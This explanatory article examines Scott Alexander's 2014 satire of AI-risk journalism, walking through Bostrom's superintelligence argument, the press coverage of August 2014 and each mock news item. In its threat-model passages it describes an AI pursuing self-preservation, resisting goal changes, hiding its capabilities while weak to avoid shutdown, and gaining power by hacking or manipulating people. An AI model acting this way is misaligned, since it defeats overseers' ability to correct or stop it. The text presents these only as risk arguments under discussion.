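# "If the Media Reported on Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk": Scott Alexander's satire of press coverage

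## What is the post, and what prompted it?

The American blogger Scott Alexander published *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, a satire of journalism, on his blog Slate Star Codex on 26 August 2014. It is roughly 400 words long and consists of a two-sentence note in square brackets followed by nine mock news items. In each item, Alexander applies something journalists did when they wrote about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) to another danger, such as a hurricane, a nuclear war or a plague.

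Alexander states no thesis, quotes no real article, explains none of the jokes and gives journalists no advice. Readers have to supply the AI side of every comparison from their memory of what newspapers and websites had recently published. That was easy in August 2014, after a month of headlines about AI. It is harder now, and the jokes make little sense to readers who don't know the argument those journalists were trying to report.

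Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist. According to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he graduated from medical school in Ireland in 2012, did his residency at a hospital in Michigan and launched Slate Star Codex in early 2013. In *Still Alive* (2021), he explains that he used a pseudonym because an interviewer for a psychiatry job had found an earlier blog under his real name and questioned whether a blogger could be a responsible professional. He also did not want patients to be able to look him up. He had already written about AI risk a month before the satire, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay on how competition makes people sacrifice things they value. One of the bad endings it describes is a superintelligence that pursues some random goal at the expense of everything else.

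### The argument behind the headlines

"AI risk" in the post's title means the danger that AI more capable than people will escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. It does not mean lost jobs or buggy software, though news stories often confused it with these. Many of the people who worry about AI risk consider it an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential risk.

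In the summer of 2014, most readers met the argument in the version given by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* defines a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it beats people at only one thing. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) credits the book with bringing the word into general use and lending authority to an idea that many people had regarded as science fiction.

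Miles Brundage (2015) goes carefully through the steps of Bostrom's argument in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. The argument begins with machines that match human ability. Bostrom does not give a date for them, but he reads expert opinion as giving a fairly large chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century, with some chance that it comes much sooner or much later. He also considers other routes to superintelligence, including computer emulations of the brain and genetic enhancement, but thinks AI is the most plausible.

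The next step is for AI to improve beyond the human level. A digital mind has advantages over a brain because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also thinks people overrate the range of human intelligence. He borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range needs to improve only a little more to pass the top.

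How fast it would go on from there depends on a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers do the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can add people and money. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself contributes most of the effort, so every gain in intelligence also increases the effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays flat, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the "intelligence explosion" of the news stories. If recalcitrance rises as quickly as effort, the two cancel out and improvement continues at a steady pace. Bostrom does not exclude a slow takeoff, but he argues that a fast or moderate one is likely enough to plan for, and that a single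 project might then get so far ahead of its rivals that it could achieve its goals globally, whatever they were.

The publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), on the Oxford Martin School's website, uses gorillas to explain why that would be bad for people. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their fate now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do. Our fate would likewise depend more on what a superintelligence did than on what we did.

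Depending on a more capable being would be harmless if it wanted what people want. The last part of the argument explains why it might not, using two claims Bostrom had already made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage's example is an agent as clever as Einstein whose only ambition is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That would be bizarre in a person, but it is logically possible, and a designed system need not have human motives. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means to them, such as staying in existence, stopping anyone from changing their goals, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources.

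The two theses are alarming only in combination, because together they imply that a superintelligence with an innocent goal could compete with people for everything they need. The stock example is the paper-clip maximizer, which Angela Chen retells in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014). A machine whose goal is to get as many paper clips as possible collects them, works out that it would collect more if it were smarter, and improves itself. It eventually turns the Earth into a paper-clip factory, without malice at any point. Stating a better goal is harder than it sounds, since a machine does what its makers asked even if they wish they had asked for something else. Brundage quotes a warning from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

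Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is the likely default if nobody solves this control problem in advance, and that work on it should therefore start early, even if the machines are decades away. He is arguing for preparation rather than predicting doom, and his argument does not depend on the AI of 2014 being impressive.

Much of it was open to dispute at the time. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage cites, replied that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology predicts how fast it then progresses, which is a problem for a formula with effort in the numerator. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that AI research might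 one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. These are serious objections, but they concern the speed of the takeoff and don't affect the argument about goals. A slower takeoff would give people valuable time to notice a badly chosen goal, but they would still have to find a better one. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, makes a different kind of reply. It accepts that some threat remains but argues that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and not to delay the benefits of AI out of fear of very improbable outcomes.

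### From the book to the post

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014. It came out in the United States on 1 September, according to Alyssa Newcomb's ABC News article *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). So most Americans who heard of the book's argument in August probably heard it from journalists or from Elon Musk.

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August. He wrote that people needed to be "super careful" with AI and called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet that day, he hoped that humans are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they are. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Scripps News dated the first tweet to Saturday, 2 August, presumably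 because it was still Saturday evening in the United States.

The press covered the tweet at once. ABC News published its story on 4 August, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that Twitter users had shared or favourited the tweet thousands of times. On 5 August, *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, noted that Tech Times and Business Insider had begun pointing out how few institutes studied the question. The coverage was mostly about Musk. Newcomb's story gives Bostrom's book a couple of sentences and also mentions that Musk had enjoyed *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

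Researchers took the opportunity to address the public themselves. On 14 August, in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, Armstrong (2014) told general readers that the real danger is nothing like the Terminator, which has every frightening quality except extreme intelligence. Interviews with Bostrom also appeared. In one, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Kathleen Miles reported his view that AI could either cure disease and hunger or take over and possibly kill many or all humans.

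Vox, an explanatory news site, published its own interview on 19 August. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, Dylan Matthews (2014) summarised the core of the argument in two clear paragraphs, then referred readers to the Terminator films for how things might turn out. Ron Czapala (2014) posted the link on an electronics hobbyists' forum the same day, under its original headline. The first person to reply said that most residents of Oxford think such professors are "wazzocks", British slang for idiots, but a long and fairly thoughtful discussion followed.

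Vox also ran a rebuttal by another of its writers, Timothy B. Lee. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised it on 28 August. Lee gave five reasons not to worry, including that machines depend on people for energy and repairs and that power comes more from relationships than from intelligence. Some commenters under Alexander's post argued over a Vox article whose numbered points match Lee's.

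Alexander's satire appeared a week after the Vox interview. The commenters read it as a response to that month's coverage, which is a natural inference from the dates, but Alexander names no article as his target. He mentions only one possible source of inspiration, and he denies that it inspired the post.

### The opening note

Alexander says in the first sentence of the bracketed note that a recent Facebook post by Robert Wiblin on the same topic did not inspire his own, and he acknowledges the coincidence. Wiblin, who later became known as the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, joked in the comments that being acknowledged as not the inspiration for a Slate Star Codex post meant he had made it in the world. The coincidence has slight value as evidence, because Wiblin made the same comparison and so Alexander was not alone in noticing something odd about the coverage. But both moved in circles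 that already took AI risk seriously, and a journalist or a sceptical computer scientist might have noticed other things.

In the note's second, more important sentence, Alexander says the media did a much better job than he expected and "deserves some credit", but that he will "snark anyway".

The coverage partly bears out that concession. Adam Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, started from the tweets but also quoted Bostrom on why a superintelligence need not share human values, explained how a question-answering machine might become dangerous, and passed on Armstrong's example of an email filter that stops viruses by killing everyone who could send one. A reader who finished the article would have understood the argument reasonably well. Other stories did worse, such as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014), which described Bostrom's book as one that "involves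 a robot uprising". A year later Brundage still thought that mischaracterisations of Bostrom abounded in the media, though his examples were opinion pieces rather than news reports, and they tried to debunk the worry by pointing to the limits of existing AI.

The title is broader than Alexander's actual complaint. "The media" sounds like a charge against the press as a whole, but he says in his note that the press as a whole beat his expectations. He objects that some stories handled AI risk in ways that would look absurd if the subject were a hurricane. He doesn't say in the post how probable an AI catastrophe is. When a reader objected about this, he answered in the comments that the relevant question was whether journalists were reacting to the danger appropriately.

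Alexander's praise of the coverage as "better than I expected" is also limited, because he does not say what he expected. Someone who expected only stories about killer robots could be pleasantly surprised by fairly poor reporting. He also does not say in the note whether the habits he mocks appeared in most of the stories he had read or only a few bad ones. Finding out would require collecting the articles and counting, which he was not trying to do in a humorous post.

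## What does each joke say about how journalists wrote?

Alexander did not explain his jokes, but in the comments under *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, a reader called Daniel H listed the fault he saw behind most of the jokes, and Alexander thanked him. The list is the nearest thing to an approved reading. Daniel H said he did not understand the joke about hurricane forecasters, which another reader explained to him, and he left out the one about a Russian invasion. News stories from 2014 help explain the jokes he missed. They can show that journalists had the habits Alexander mocked, but since he named no targets, they can't show that he had read those particular stories.

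### Action films, carbon dioxide and lost jobs

In the first mock item, Islamic terrorists take over a failed state. Alexander's imaginary reporter introduces this as a staple of action films and Tom Clancy thrillers, and only then mentions that some experts think it could really happen. This is absurdly roundabout, because in August 2014 Islamic State already held large parts of Iraq and Syria. Alexander is mocking journalists who introduce AI risk with science fiction.

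Several real articles about AI risk referred to science fiction or comic books. Newcomb wrote for ABC that Musk's warning sounded like a science fiction novel, but that the world listens when he talks about the future. Miles used almost the same construction, writing that Bostrom's scenario sounds like "a science fiction flick", but that recent moves by technology companies may suggest otherwise. The Christian Science Monitor compared the future Musk feared to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Raw Story (2014), a news site, mentioned *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Pasick began with Musk's resemblance to the comic-book hero Tony Stark and called AI his "new villain".

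After comparing the danger to a film, most of these journalists went on to say that it might be real. Introducing that with "but" implies that the resemblance counts against the danger, and that some fact about Musk or Google has to outweigh it. A screenwriter's use of an idea is not evidence for or against it. Daniel H described the fault as thinking that whatever happened in a film can't happen in real life, and he pointed out that cell phones also appeared on television first. His description doesn't quite match the mock item or what the journalists wrote.

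Films also lead readers to look for the wrong details. A reader who expects a vengeful robot soldier would not think to worry about a spam filter, which Armstrong used in place of the Terminator in his August article. He pointed out that such a program, a variant of his lethal email filter, would have a reason to hide how far it would go to stop spam while it was still weak, because it could not achieve its goal if someone turned it off.

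Journalists did not always start the comparison to *Terminator*. IBTimes UK quoted a June interview in which Musk himself brought up the film, remarking that the people in it hadn't expected a Terminator-like outcome either. skluug's blog post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) defends the comparison outright, because AI may one day be more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which is roughly what happens in the films. If so, the film is a fair illustration, and the only mistake is to treat the resemblance as a reason to doubt the risk.

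The second item reports that dangerous "runaway global warming" could begin if carbon dioxide reaches 500 parts per million. More conservative scientists then tell the public not to worry, because levels "are not that high yet". The level in 2014 was just under 400 and rising by about 2 a year, so it would have taken about fifty years to reach 500. The reassurance is true, but it doesn't address the warning about what would happen if the level rose. To do that, the scientists would have to show that carbon dioxide will stay below 500 or that 500 is harmless.

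Business Insider came very close to this in its story on Musk's tweet. It quoted Bostrom as saying that the threat came from a future superintelligence, not from machine intelligence "the way it is today". Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor who advised the AI company Vicarious, then said that, without some unforeseeable paradigm shift, AI was not at the point where people should truly worry about it going out of control. The reporter concluded that "the robot takeover is not imminent", though Bostrom had never said it was. Olshausen's opinion is still useful, because he gave a reason to expect a long wait, which was how little anyone understood about the brain. But a long wait is reassuring only if the preparations take less time, and the story does not discuss how long they would take.

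Some later sceptics made better arguments. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported the view of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Whether or not he was right, this is like arguing that carbon dioxide will never reach 500 parts per million. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) gave a weaker reason, reporting that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible because the AI of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door.

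The third item is a warning that a nuclear war could destroy human civilization and that, if the bombs hit manufacturing centers, thousands of people could also lose their jobs. As Daniel H put it, there won't be mass unemployment if nobody is left to be unemployed. Journalists writing about AI have the same habit of setting job losses beside extinction as if the two were comparable.

The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all*, a March 2014 interview with Armstrong, puts job loss and extinction side by side. It opens with a single question about whether computers could take all our jobs and eventually wipe us out, and a later subheading is about the threat to the reader's job. The lesser danger comes first, and Armstrong did say that near-total unemployment would be the first effect of human-level AI. He also described why unemployment keeps coming up, in terms that apply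 to any journalist who wants readers: people are much more interested when he talks about everyone losing their job than when he talks about human extinction, because unemployment seems more "real" to them.

The nuclear joke is a little unfair here. In the mock item, people lose their jobs because of the bombs, but AI could put people out of work without any catastrophe. Job losses are therefore a legitimate subject for a story about AI. They become a distraction when a reporter presents them as another drawback of human extinction, or covers them instead of extinction.

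### Paychecks, pictures and landslides

In his fourth item, Alexander asks readers whether their boss ever paid them a few days late, or their supermarket stopped stocking their favorite cookie. If so, he writes, they might not be surprised to hear that many analysts expect a depression lasting decades. Daniel H's AI version is a computer that gets 5% faster, which gives no information about the Singularity, some people's name for the point when self-improving AI transforms the world.

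Writers on unfamiliar subjects need a familiar example to start from, but it has to work in the same way as the thing it introduces. Armstrong's spam filter does, because it shows how an innocent goal becomes dangerous in a powerful machine. A late paycheck usually has nothing to do with what causes a depression, so readers learn nothing from it and come away thinking of a depression as a large annoyance. None of the August stories about Musk's tweet opens this way, and neither does Miles's interview with Bostrom or The Next Web's with Armstrong. Those stories don't support the joke, though Alexander may have seen such an opening elsewhere.

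The fifth item is in square brackets because it describes a page rather than imitating a text. An informative and scientifically rigorous article about climate change appears under a picture of the Statue of Liberty buried in ice, from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age. This is the only item in which Alexander has no complaint about the writing, but anyone who only glances at the page will remember the film.

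The Next Web's interview fits this joke almost perfectly. Armstrong tells readers to forget about the Terminator, since such robots are "basically just armoured bears", and a photograph of a full-size Terminator appears directly after his explanation. The page also shows HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, and the robot boy from *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. Raw Story used a stock image titled "Robot cyborg war machine". Even Armstrong's own article, on the science news site Phys.org, had a picture with a joking caption about Scarlett Johansson.

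Sceptics disliked the pictures too. According to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun complained that the press used to put the Terminator on articles about AI "100 percent" of the time. He was surely exaggerating, but his complaint shows that people could find the pictures misleading without sharing Alexander's worries. Daniel H doubted that the habit was peculiar to AI. He said he would be somewhat surprised if the climate article in the joke did not exist exactly as Alexander described it. If he is right, the joke is accurate about the press but is no evidence that journalists treated AI worse than other dangers.

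In the sixth item, the imaginary reporter writes that a giant asteroid could smash into Earth at any time. "Indeed", the reporter continues, avalanches and landslides have already blocked several major roads, and geologists think that stabilizing the nation's cliffs may be the answer. Asteroids and landslides have only falling rock in common. This is a bigger mistake than the one in the nuclear war item, where the unemployment is at least a consequence of the war. Here the reporter offers a solution to a different, smaller problem, so a reader might think experts know how to deal with the asteroid. Daniel H took the landslides to stand for ordinary present-day computer problems, which have almost nothing to do with AI risk.

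A news story from early 2014 on the Oxford Martin School's website partly matches the joke about the asteroid and the landslides. It covers Google's £400m purchase of DeepMind, a British AI company, and quotes Armstrong, whose institute studied threats to human survival. He warns about unemployment in logistics, administration and insurance underwriting, and about mass surveillance by computers that recognise faces. The story doesn't mention extinction, so it includes the lesser dangers, like the joke's landslides, but omits the equivalent of the asteroid. That makes it an incomplete account of what worried Armstrong. It isn't a confused one, because Armstrong introduced these dangers on the radio as "short term risks" and the reporter didn't raise a larger danger and then drop it.

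### Nerds with giant brains

The seventh item puzzled Daniel H. In it, a group of "meteorology nerds" who have sounded the alarm about a major hurricane are now turning their "giant brains" to the question of where it will make landfall. Daniel H took "nerds" to mean simply people obsessed with the weather, exactly the people he would want predicting a hurricane. The commenter Army1987 explained that certain journalists had used the word to deride people who worried about AI, although it has no bearing on whether they are right. The joke works because a forecast of landfall is obviously useful, but the reporter makes it sound like a hobby.

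The August stories about Musk's tweet do not call the worriers nerds. Chen uses the phrase "math nerds", but to describe how people wrongly imagine superintelligent machines. The closest example in spirit is from January, when Bosker (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, wrote that a prediction by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist". Legg had said that human extinction would probably occur eventually, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was the century's number one risk. Bosker was not dismissing him, since she went on to say that Google's agreement to set up an ethics board lent his warning "a dose of reality", but she made the survivalist comparison before telling readers what he had said.

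Much more often, the August stories made the opposite mistake and took the danger seriously because of who had mentioned it. The Christian Science Monitor said such comments would be easy to dismiss as overdramatic, but that they "carry weight" when they come from an inventor as prominent as Musk. Building cars and rockets did not make Musk an authority on what a superintelligence would want, though he had some ties to the field. IBTimes UK reported that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, which he said he did to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

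The source of a warning can matter, because readers who can't judge an argument themselves have to consider who is making it, and a forecaster's record is relevant to a forecast. But readers learn nothing about that record from the word "nerd." In a later post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander recalled that in about 2007 most people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, people replied that no real experts were.

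### The battalion that could not jump at night

In the eighth item, tacticians worry that Russia might invade Ukraine. "For example", it could drop the 5th Battalion by parachute under cover of night. The reporter's experts answer that the 5th Battalion is not capable of night-time drops, and the reporter concludes that Russia will not invade. The reasoning has this form:

1. The danger could come about by route A.
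2. Route A is closed.
3. Therefore the danger will not come about.

This argument is valid only if A is the only route, and the words "for example" show that it was not. Russia had other battalions, and it also had roads. People who warn about AI are especially exposed to this reply because, when asked how a machine could hurt anyone, they have to describe a particular way, which a critic can then refute.

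A later television report, Lavelle's *Critics concerned that AI advances could wipeout mankind*, is somewhat similar. Lavelle said that some experts found the fears melodramatic, and quoted Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on how researchers there had spent 30 years trying to get a robot to pick up an object. That is a good reason not to expect robots to be a physical threat soon, but Armstrong's August article describes several ways for an AI to gain power without handling objects, such as predicting the stock market, hacking computers, or advising and manipulating people one at a time.

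Timothy B. Lee's rebuttal in Vox, which followed the interview by Matthews, is the most useful case to test. Alexander's commenters were scathing about it. One, gattsuru, parodied its style of argument by declaring future communist uprisings harmless because the rebels would lack powerful connections. Lee's reasons, as Electronic Design summarised them, are better than the parody suggests, and four of the five do not make the error that the invasion joke mocks.

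His first argument is that intelligence takes more than computing power. He wrote that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese would never become fluent, because most of what people need to solve hard problems is not written down anywhere. The argument applies to any machine that learns only by reading and thinking, so it does not depend on one scenario. Its weakness is that people can let a machine learn in other ways. The example is also less convincing now, since language models have become fluent in Chinese largely by training on text.

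Lee argued next that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Robots could do that work, but they would be extremely complex and would need other robots to service them, which would need servicing in turn. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells, which are fairly simple and copy themselves, and Lee saw no machine equivalent on the way. This argument also applies to any takeover, since any takeover would need power and spare parts. But the dependence could run both ways, so people would not necessarily be safe. Armstrong imagined an AI that offered to run economies and did it so well that people gradually became unable to manage without it.

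Lee's third reason comes closest to the joke. Some researchers hoped to copy a human brain into a computer. Lee objected that neurons are analog systems that no one can model exactly, so small errors would grow as they do in a weather simulation. But Bostrom did not think brain emulation was the most plausible route to superintelligence, and Armstrong had told The Next Web that programming an AI was a separate approach. Armstrong thought the timing of a programmed AI was much harder to predict, and its results more dangerous, because an emulation would at least have a human mind. Brain emulation is therefore a good candidate for the 5th Battalion in the joke. Even if Lee was right about it, anyone who concluded from its failure alone that superintelligence was impossible would be making the reporter's mistake. However, Lee offered it as one reason among five, and ruling out routes one at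 a time is a sound way to argue if the critic rules out all of them.

Another commenter pointed out that the weather comparison is flawed because, although predicting the actual weather is hard, it is much easier to build a model whose weather nobody could tell from the real thing. Similarly, a copied brain would only have to think as well as the original, not have exactly the same thoughts.

Lee's fourth reason is that power comes from relationships rather than intelligence. Scientists and chess prodigies do not run societies. Any plan to take over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and a computer would be no better than a human scientist at recruiting them. This objection would apply to most plans, so it is not the battalion error either. But Lee used "intelligence" to mean what chess prodigies have, while Bostrom meant ability in nearly every field, including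 making friends. Armstrong had said in March that AI would become frightening when it was "more socially adept" than people and better at politics.

Lee's last reason is that intelligence will lose its value as it becomes abundant, leaving land, energy and minerals as the most valuable resources. This does not argue against any particular scenario, and it is not very comforting. If Bostrom is right that machines with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, they would compete with people for those same resources.

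### The fascinating plague

Alexander's last item describes a new superplague that is 100% fatal, untreatable and able to cross a continent in days. The reporter finds it "certainly fascinating to think about" for anyone interested in microbiology and looks forward to more academic and "perhaps popular" discussion. It reads like the polite last paragraph of a book review. Daniel H thought a superbug called for somewhat more care than an experiment on how fish react to salty water, at least from people who believed it was dangerous.

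A reporter who doubts that the plague is real should say so and give reasons, but one who accepts the description can't reasonably respond by inviting further discussion. The mock reporter avoids choosing between these beliefs and writes in a tone that suits neither.

The matches for this joke are weak. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* recommended "a fascinating story about a group of futurists" and explained that these futurists considered AI deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. But io9 was calling the magazine article fascinating, which is normal when recommending one. Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) opened by saying that people have "long been fascinated by machine intelligence" and its potential for good and bad, but it appeared on a publisher's blog to introduce the publisher's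 own author, not in a newspaper.

### Three kinds of fault

The carbon dioxide, paycheck and invasion items each start from something true and draw a conclusion that does not follow from it. This reasoning would be just as bad if AI turned out to be harmless, so someone sceptical of AI risk has as much reason as Alexander to want it out of the newspapers.

In the nuclear war and asteroid items, the reporter changes the subject from the catastrophe to a lesser problem. Every sentence might pass a fact-check, since bombs do close factories and landslides do block roads, but the coverage misleads readers about which problem matters and how much.

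The other four, with their thrillers, film stills, nerds and fascinating microbes, signal that the matter is not serious. They are the hardest to answer because the reporter has not claimed that the danger is unreal. They can also appear in an article that is otherwise well reported, as Alexander's climate example shows. Pasick also followed his comic-book opening with a sound account of why a machine might harm people without hating them.

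## Is the comparison with other dangers fair?

In all nine jokes, Alexander takes the form of something journalists wrote about AI, changes the subject to a danger everyone understands, and lets readers judge whether the result still sounds reasonable. If a way of reporting is absurd for a hurricane, the fault is in its form and remains when the subject is AI. This substitution test is useful because most readers know how a sensible hurricane forecast reads, but few have a firm sense of how a sensible article about superintelligence would read.

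Daniel H, commenting on *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, took its point to be that the arguments and reporting techniques used for AI "prove too much". An argument proves too much if its form would equally support a plainly false conclusion. Alexander had explained the idea a year earlier in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), using the example of someone who says that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. That is absurd, so the reasoning must be bad, even if it would take an hour to work out exactly why. Alexander liked the tactic because it is quick, and a debater can easily produce an argument that takes longer to untangle than the opponent has time for.

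Oscar Cunningham, one of his readers, noted that this quick tactic shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is, and that the conclusion might still be true for other reasons. So a silly article dismissing AI risk is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Another commenter, Gilbert, objected that the tactic always depends on an analogy, which may be wrong. In a stock example he discussed, someone condemns slavery because masters beat their slaves, and an opponent replies that this would condemn marriage too, because some husbands beat their wives. Gilbert answered that the cases differ because treating people as objects is the whole point of slavery but an abuse of marriage. A substitution is fair only if the new subject matches the old one in the respects the argument relies on.

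### Bugmaster's objection

A commenter called Bugmaster argued that the dangers Alexander compares are not alike. He wrote that some, including Islamic terrorism, hurricanes, global warming and local economic crashes, were already happening or had happened in the past two years. Asteroid impacts, worldwide crashes and plagues had happened further back and left good evidence. Nuclear war was still in the future, but its mechanisms were so well understood that its effects were predictable. The Singularity had never happened, its mechanisms were poorly understood or even mysterious, and its effects were unpredictable almost by definition. So the absurdity of a relaxed story about a hurricane did not carry over to one about AI.

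Several of the dangers in the satire are more extreme than anything on record, so they differ less from AI than Bugmaster's grouping suggests. Plagues have happened, but none has killed everyone it infected and crossed a continent in days, and no nuclear war has destroyed civilization. His argument about mechanisms is stronger. A physicist can estimate an asteroid's damage from its mass and speed, but nobody in 2014 could do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

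Daniel H replied that no metaphor is perfect, and that Alexander was illustrating a style of reporting that would be ridiculous in any context, not putting AI in the same category as the other dangers. Bugmaster thought Alexander meant that the media take the other dangers seriously, that AI is a danger exactly like them, and that it is therefore ridiculous to lampoon it. That argument would fail unless AI really did resemble a hurricane. Daniel H's reading requires only that a late paycheck be a silly way to introduce a story about a depression.

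Alexander agreed with Daniel H that the question was how journalists reacted, not how likely an AI catastrophe is. He wrote that an economic collapse may not be very likely either, but that this doesn't affect whether a reporter should use a late paycheck to introduce the subject.

Bugmaster agreed about the paycheck but not about likelihood, which he said directly affects how much discussion a danger deserves. Global warming is already happening, so it is everyone's problem. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant stars, are very unlikely ever to affect people, so they interest a few specialists and nobody expects newspapers to cover them widely. This is a sensible rule for how much to publish, but it doesn't count against the jokes, because none of them is about newspapers publishing too little.

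In 2021, Alexander used the same test in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, and a reader raised a sharper version of the objection. The economist Daron Acemoglu had written in The Washington Post that people should fear what AI is now and stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Alexander imagined someone arguing that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires. In a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he quoted the reader, Eugene Norman, who called this a bad analogy. Norman wrote that climate change today leads to more climate change later, but today's narrow AI, which does one kind of task, will not lead to superintelligence.

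Alexander answered that researchers were making learning systems steadily more general, citing a DeepMind program that had mastered Go and then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. Whoever was right, Norman had given a reason not to worry about superintelligence, which Alexander said Acemoglu's article never did. The substitution had revealed this missing step, and once a critic supplies it, readers can judge the argument.

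### Fifty-four years to 500

The carbon dioxide joke shows most clearly why a bad argument can be bad at any level of risk. According to NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, in *2014 State of the Climate*, the global average in 2014 was 397.2 parts per million, 1.9 more than the year before. At that rate, the time left before it reached 500 was:

(500 − 397.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 54 years

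That would have been in the late 2060s. The threshold of 500 parts per million for runaway warming is only the premise of the joke, and climate science has not established it.

Suppose, though, that scientists disagree about whether 500 is dangerous. One thinks the probability is 90% and another thinks it is 1%. They then learn that the level is 397. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, each of them should multiply the odds they started with by this ratio:

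probability of a level of 397 if 500 is dangerous ÷ probability of a level of 397 if 500 is harmless

The ratio is 1, because what would happen at 500 has no influence on how much carbon dioxide was in the air in 2014. "Not that high yet" should therefore leave both the worried scientist and the relaxed one believing exactly what they believed before.

The reassurance does imply that there is some time left, though perhaps less than the 2014 figures suggested. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* lists yearly increases at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which are close to the global ones and averaged about 2.6 parts per million from 2015 to 2024. NOAA's figure for the level there in June 2026 was 431.44. At that rate, the remaining 68.6 would take about 26 years, so the level would reach 500 in the early 2050s, some sixteen years sooner than the earlier figures implied. The reassurance was still true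 in 2026 and will remain true until the level reaches 500, when it will be too late to be of use.

AI had no equivalent of parts per million, so a reader told that it was "not that advanced yet" could not do even this calculation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a September 2014 LessWrong post for a weekly discussion of Bostrom's book, collected the forecasts then available. In one set of surveys, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Robin Hanson had instead asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, and a common answer was 5% of the remaining distance. At that pace, human-level AI would take centuries. The weakness of existing AI was some evidence for a long wait, but it could not settle a disagreement that large. In this respect, Bugmaster was right that AI differs from the other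 dangers, and "not yet" is less informative about AI than about carbon dioxide.

### Which jokes depend on the odds

The superplague joke is different. The reporter's detached tone is absurd because the plague apparently already exists. The same tone would suit a danger that will almost certainly never affect the reader. Nobody would laugh if a reporter called gamma-ray bursts fascinating to think about for anyone interested in astronomy, and looked forward to further academic discussion. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as a harmful gamma-ray burst could reasonably write about it in that tone.

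Bugmaster called the event that AI risk researchers were trying to prevent "vanishingly unlikely". Others put the chance much higher. In his 2021 reply to readers, Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI, which is high enough to matter to people outside the field.

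Most of the other jokes work whatever the odds are.

| Mock news item | Does the fault depend on how likely the danger is? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists as a staple of action films | Partly: a film is never evidence against a danger, but it can be a natural way to introduce one that nobody has seen |
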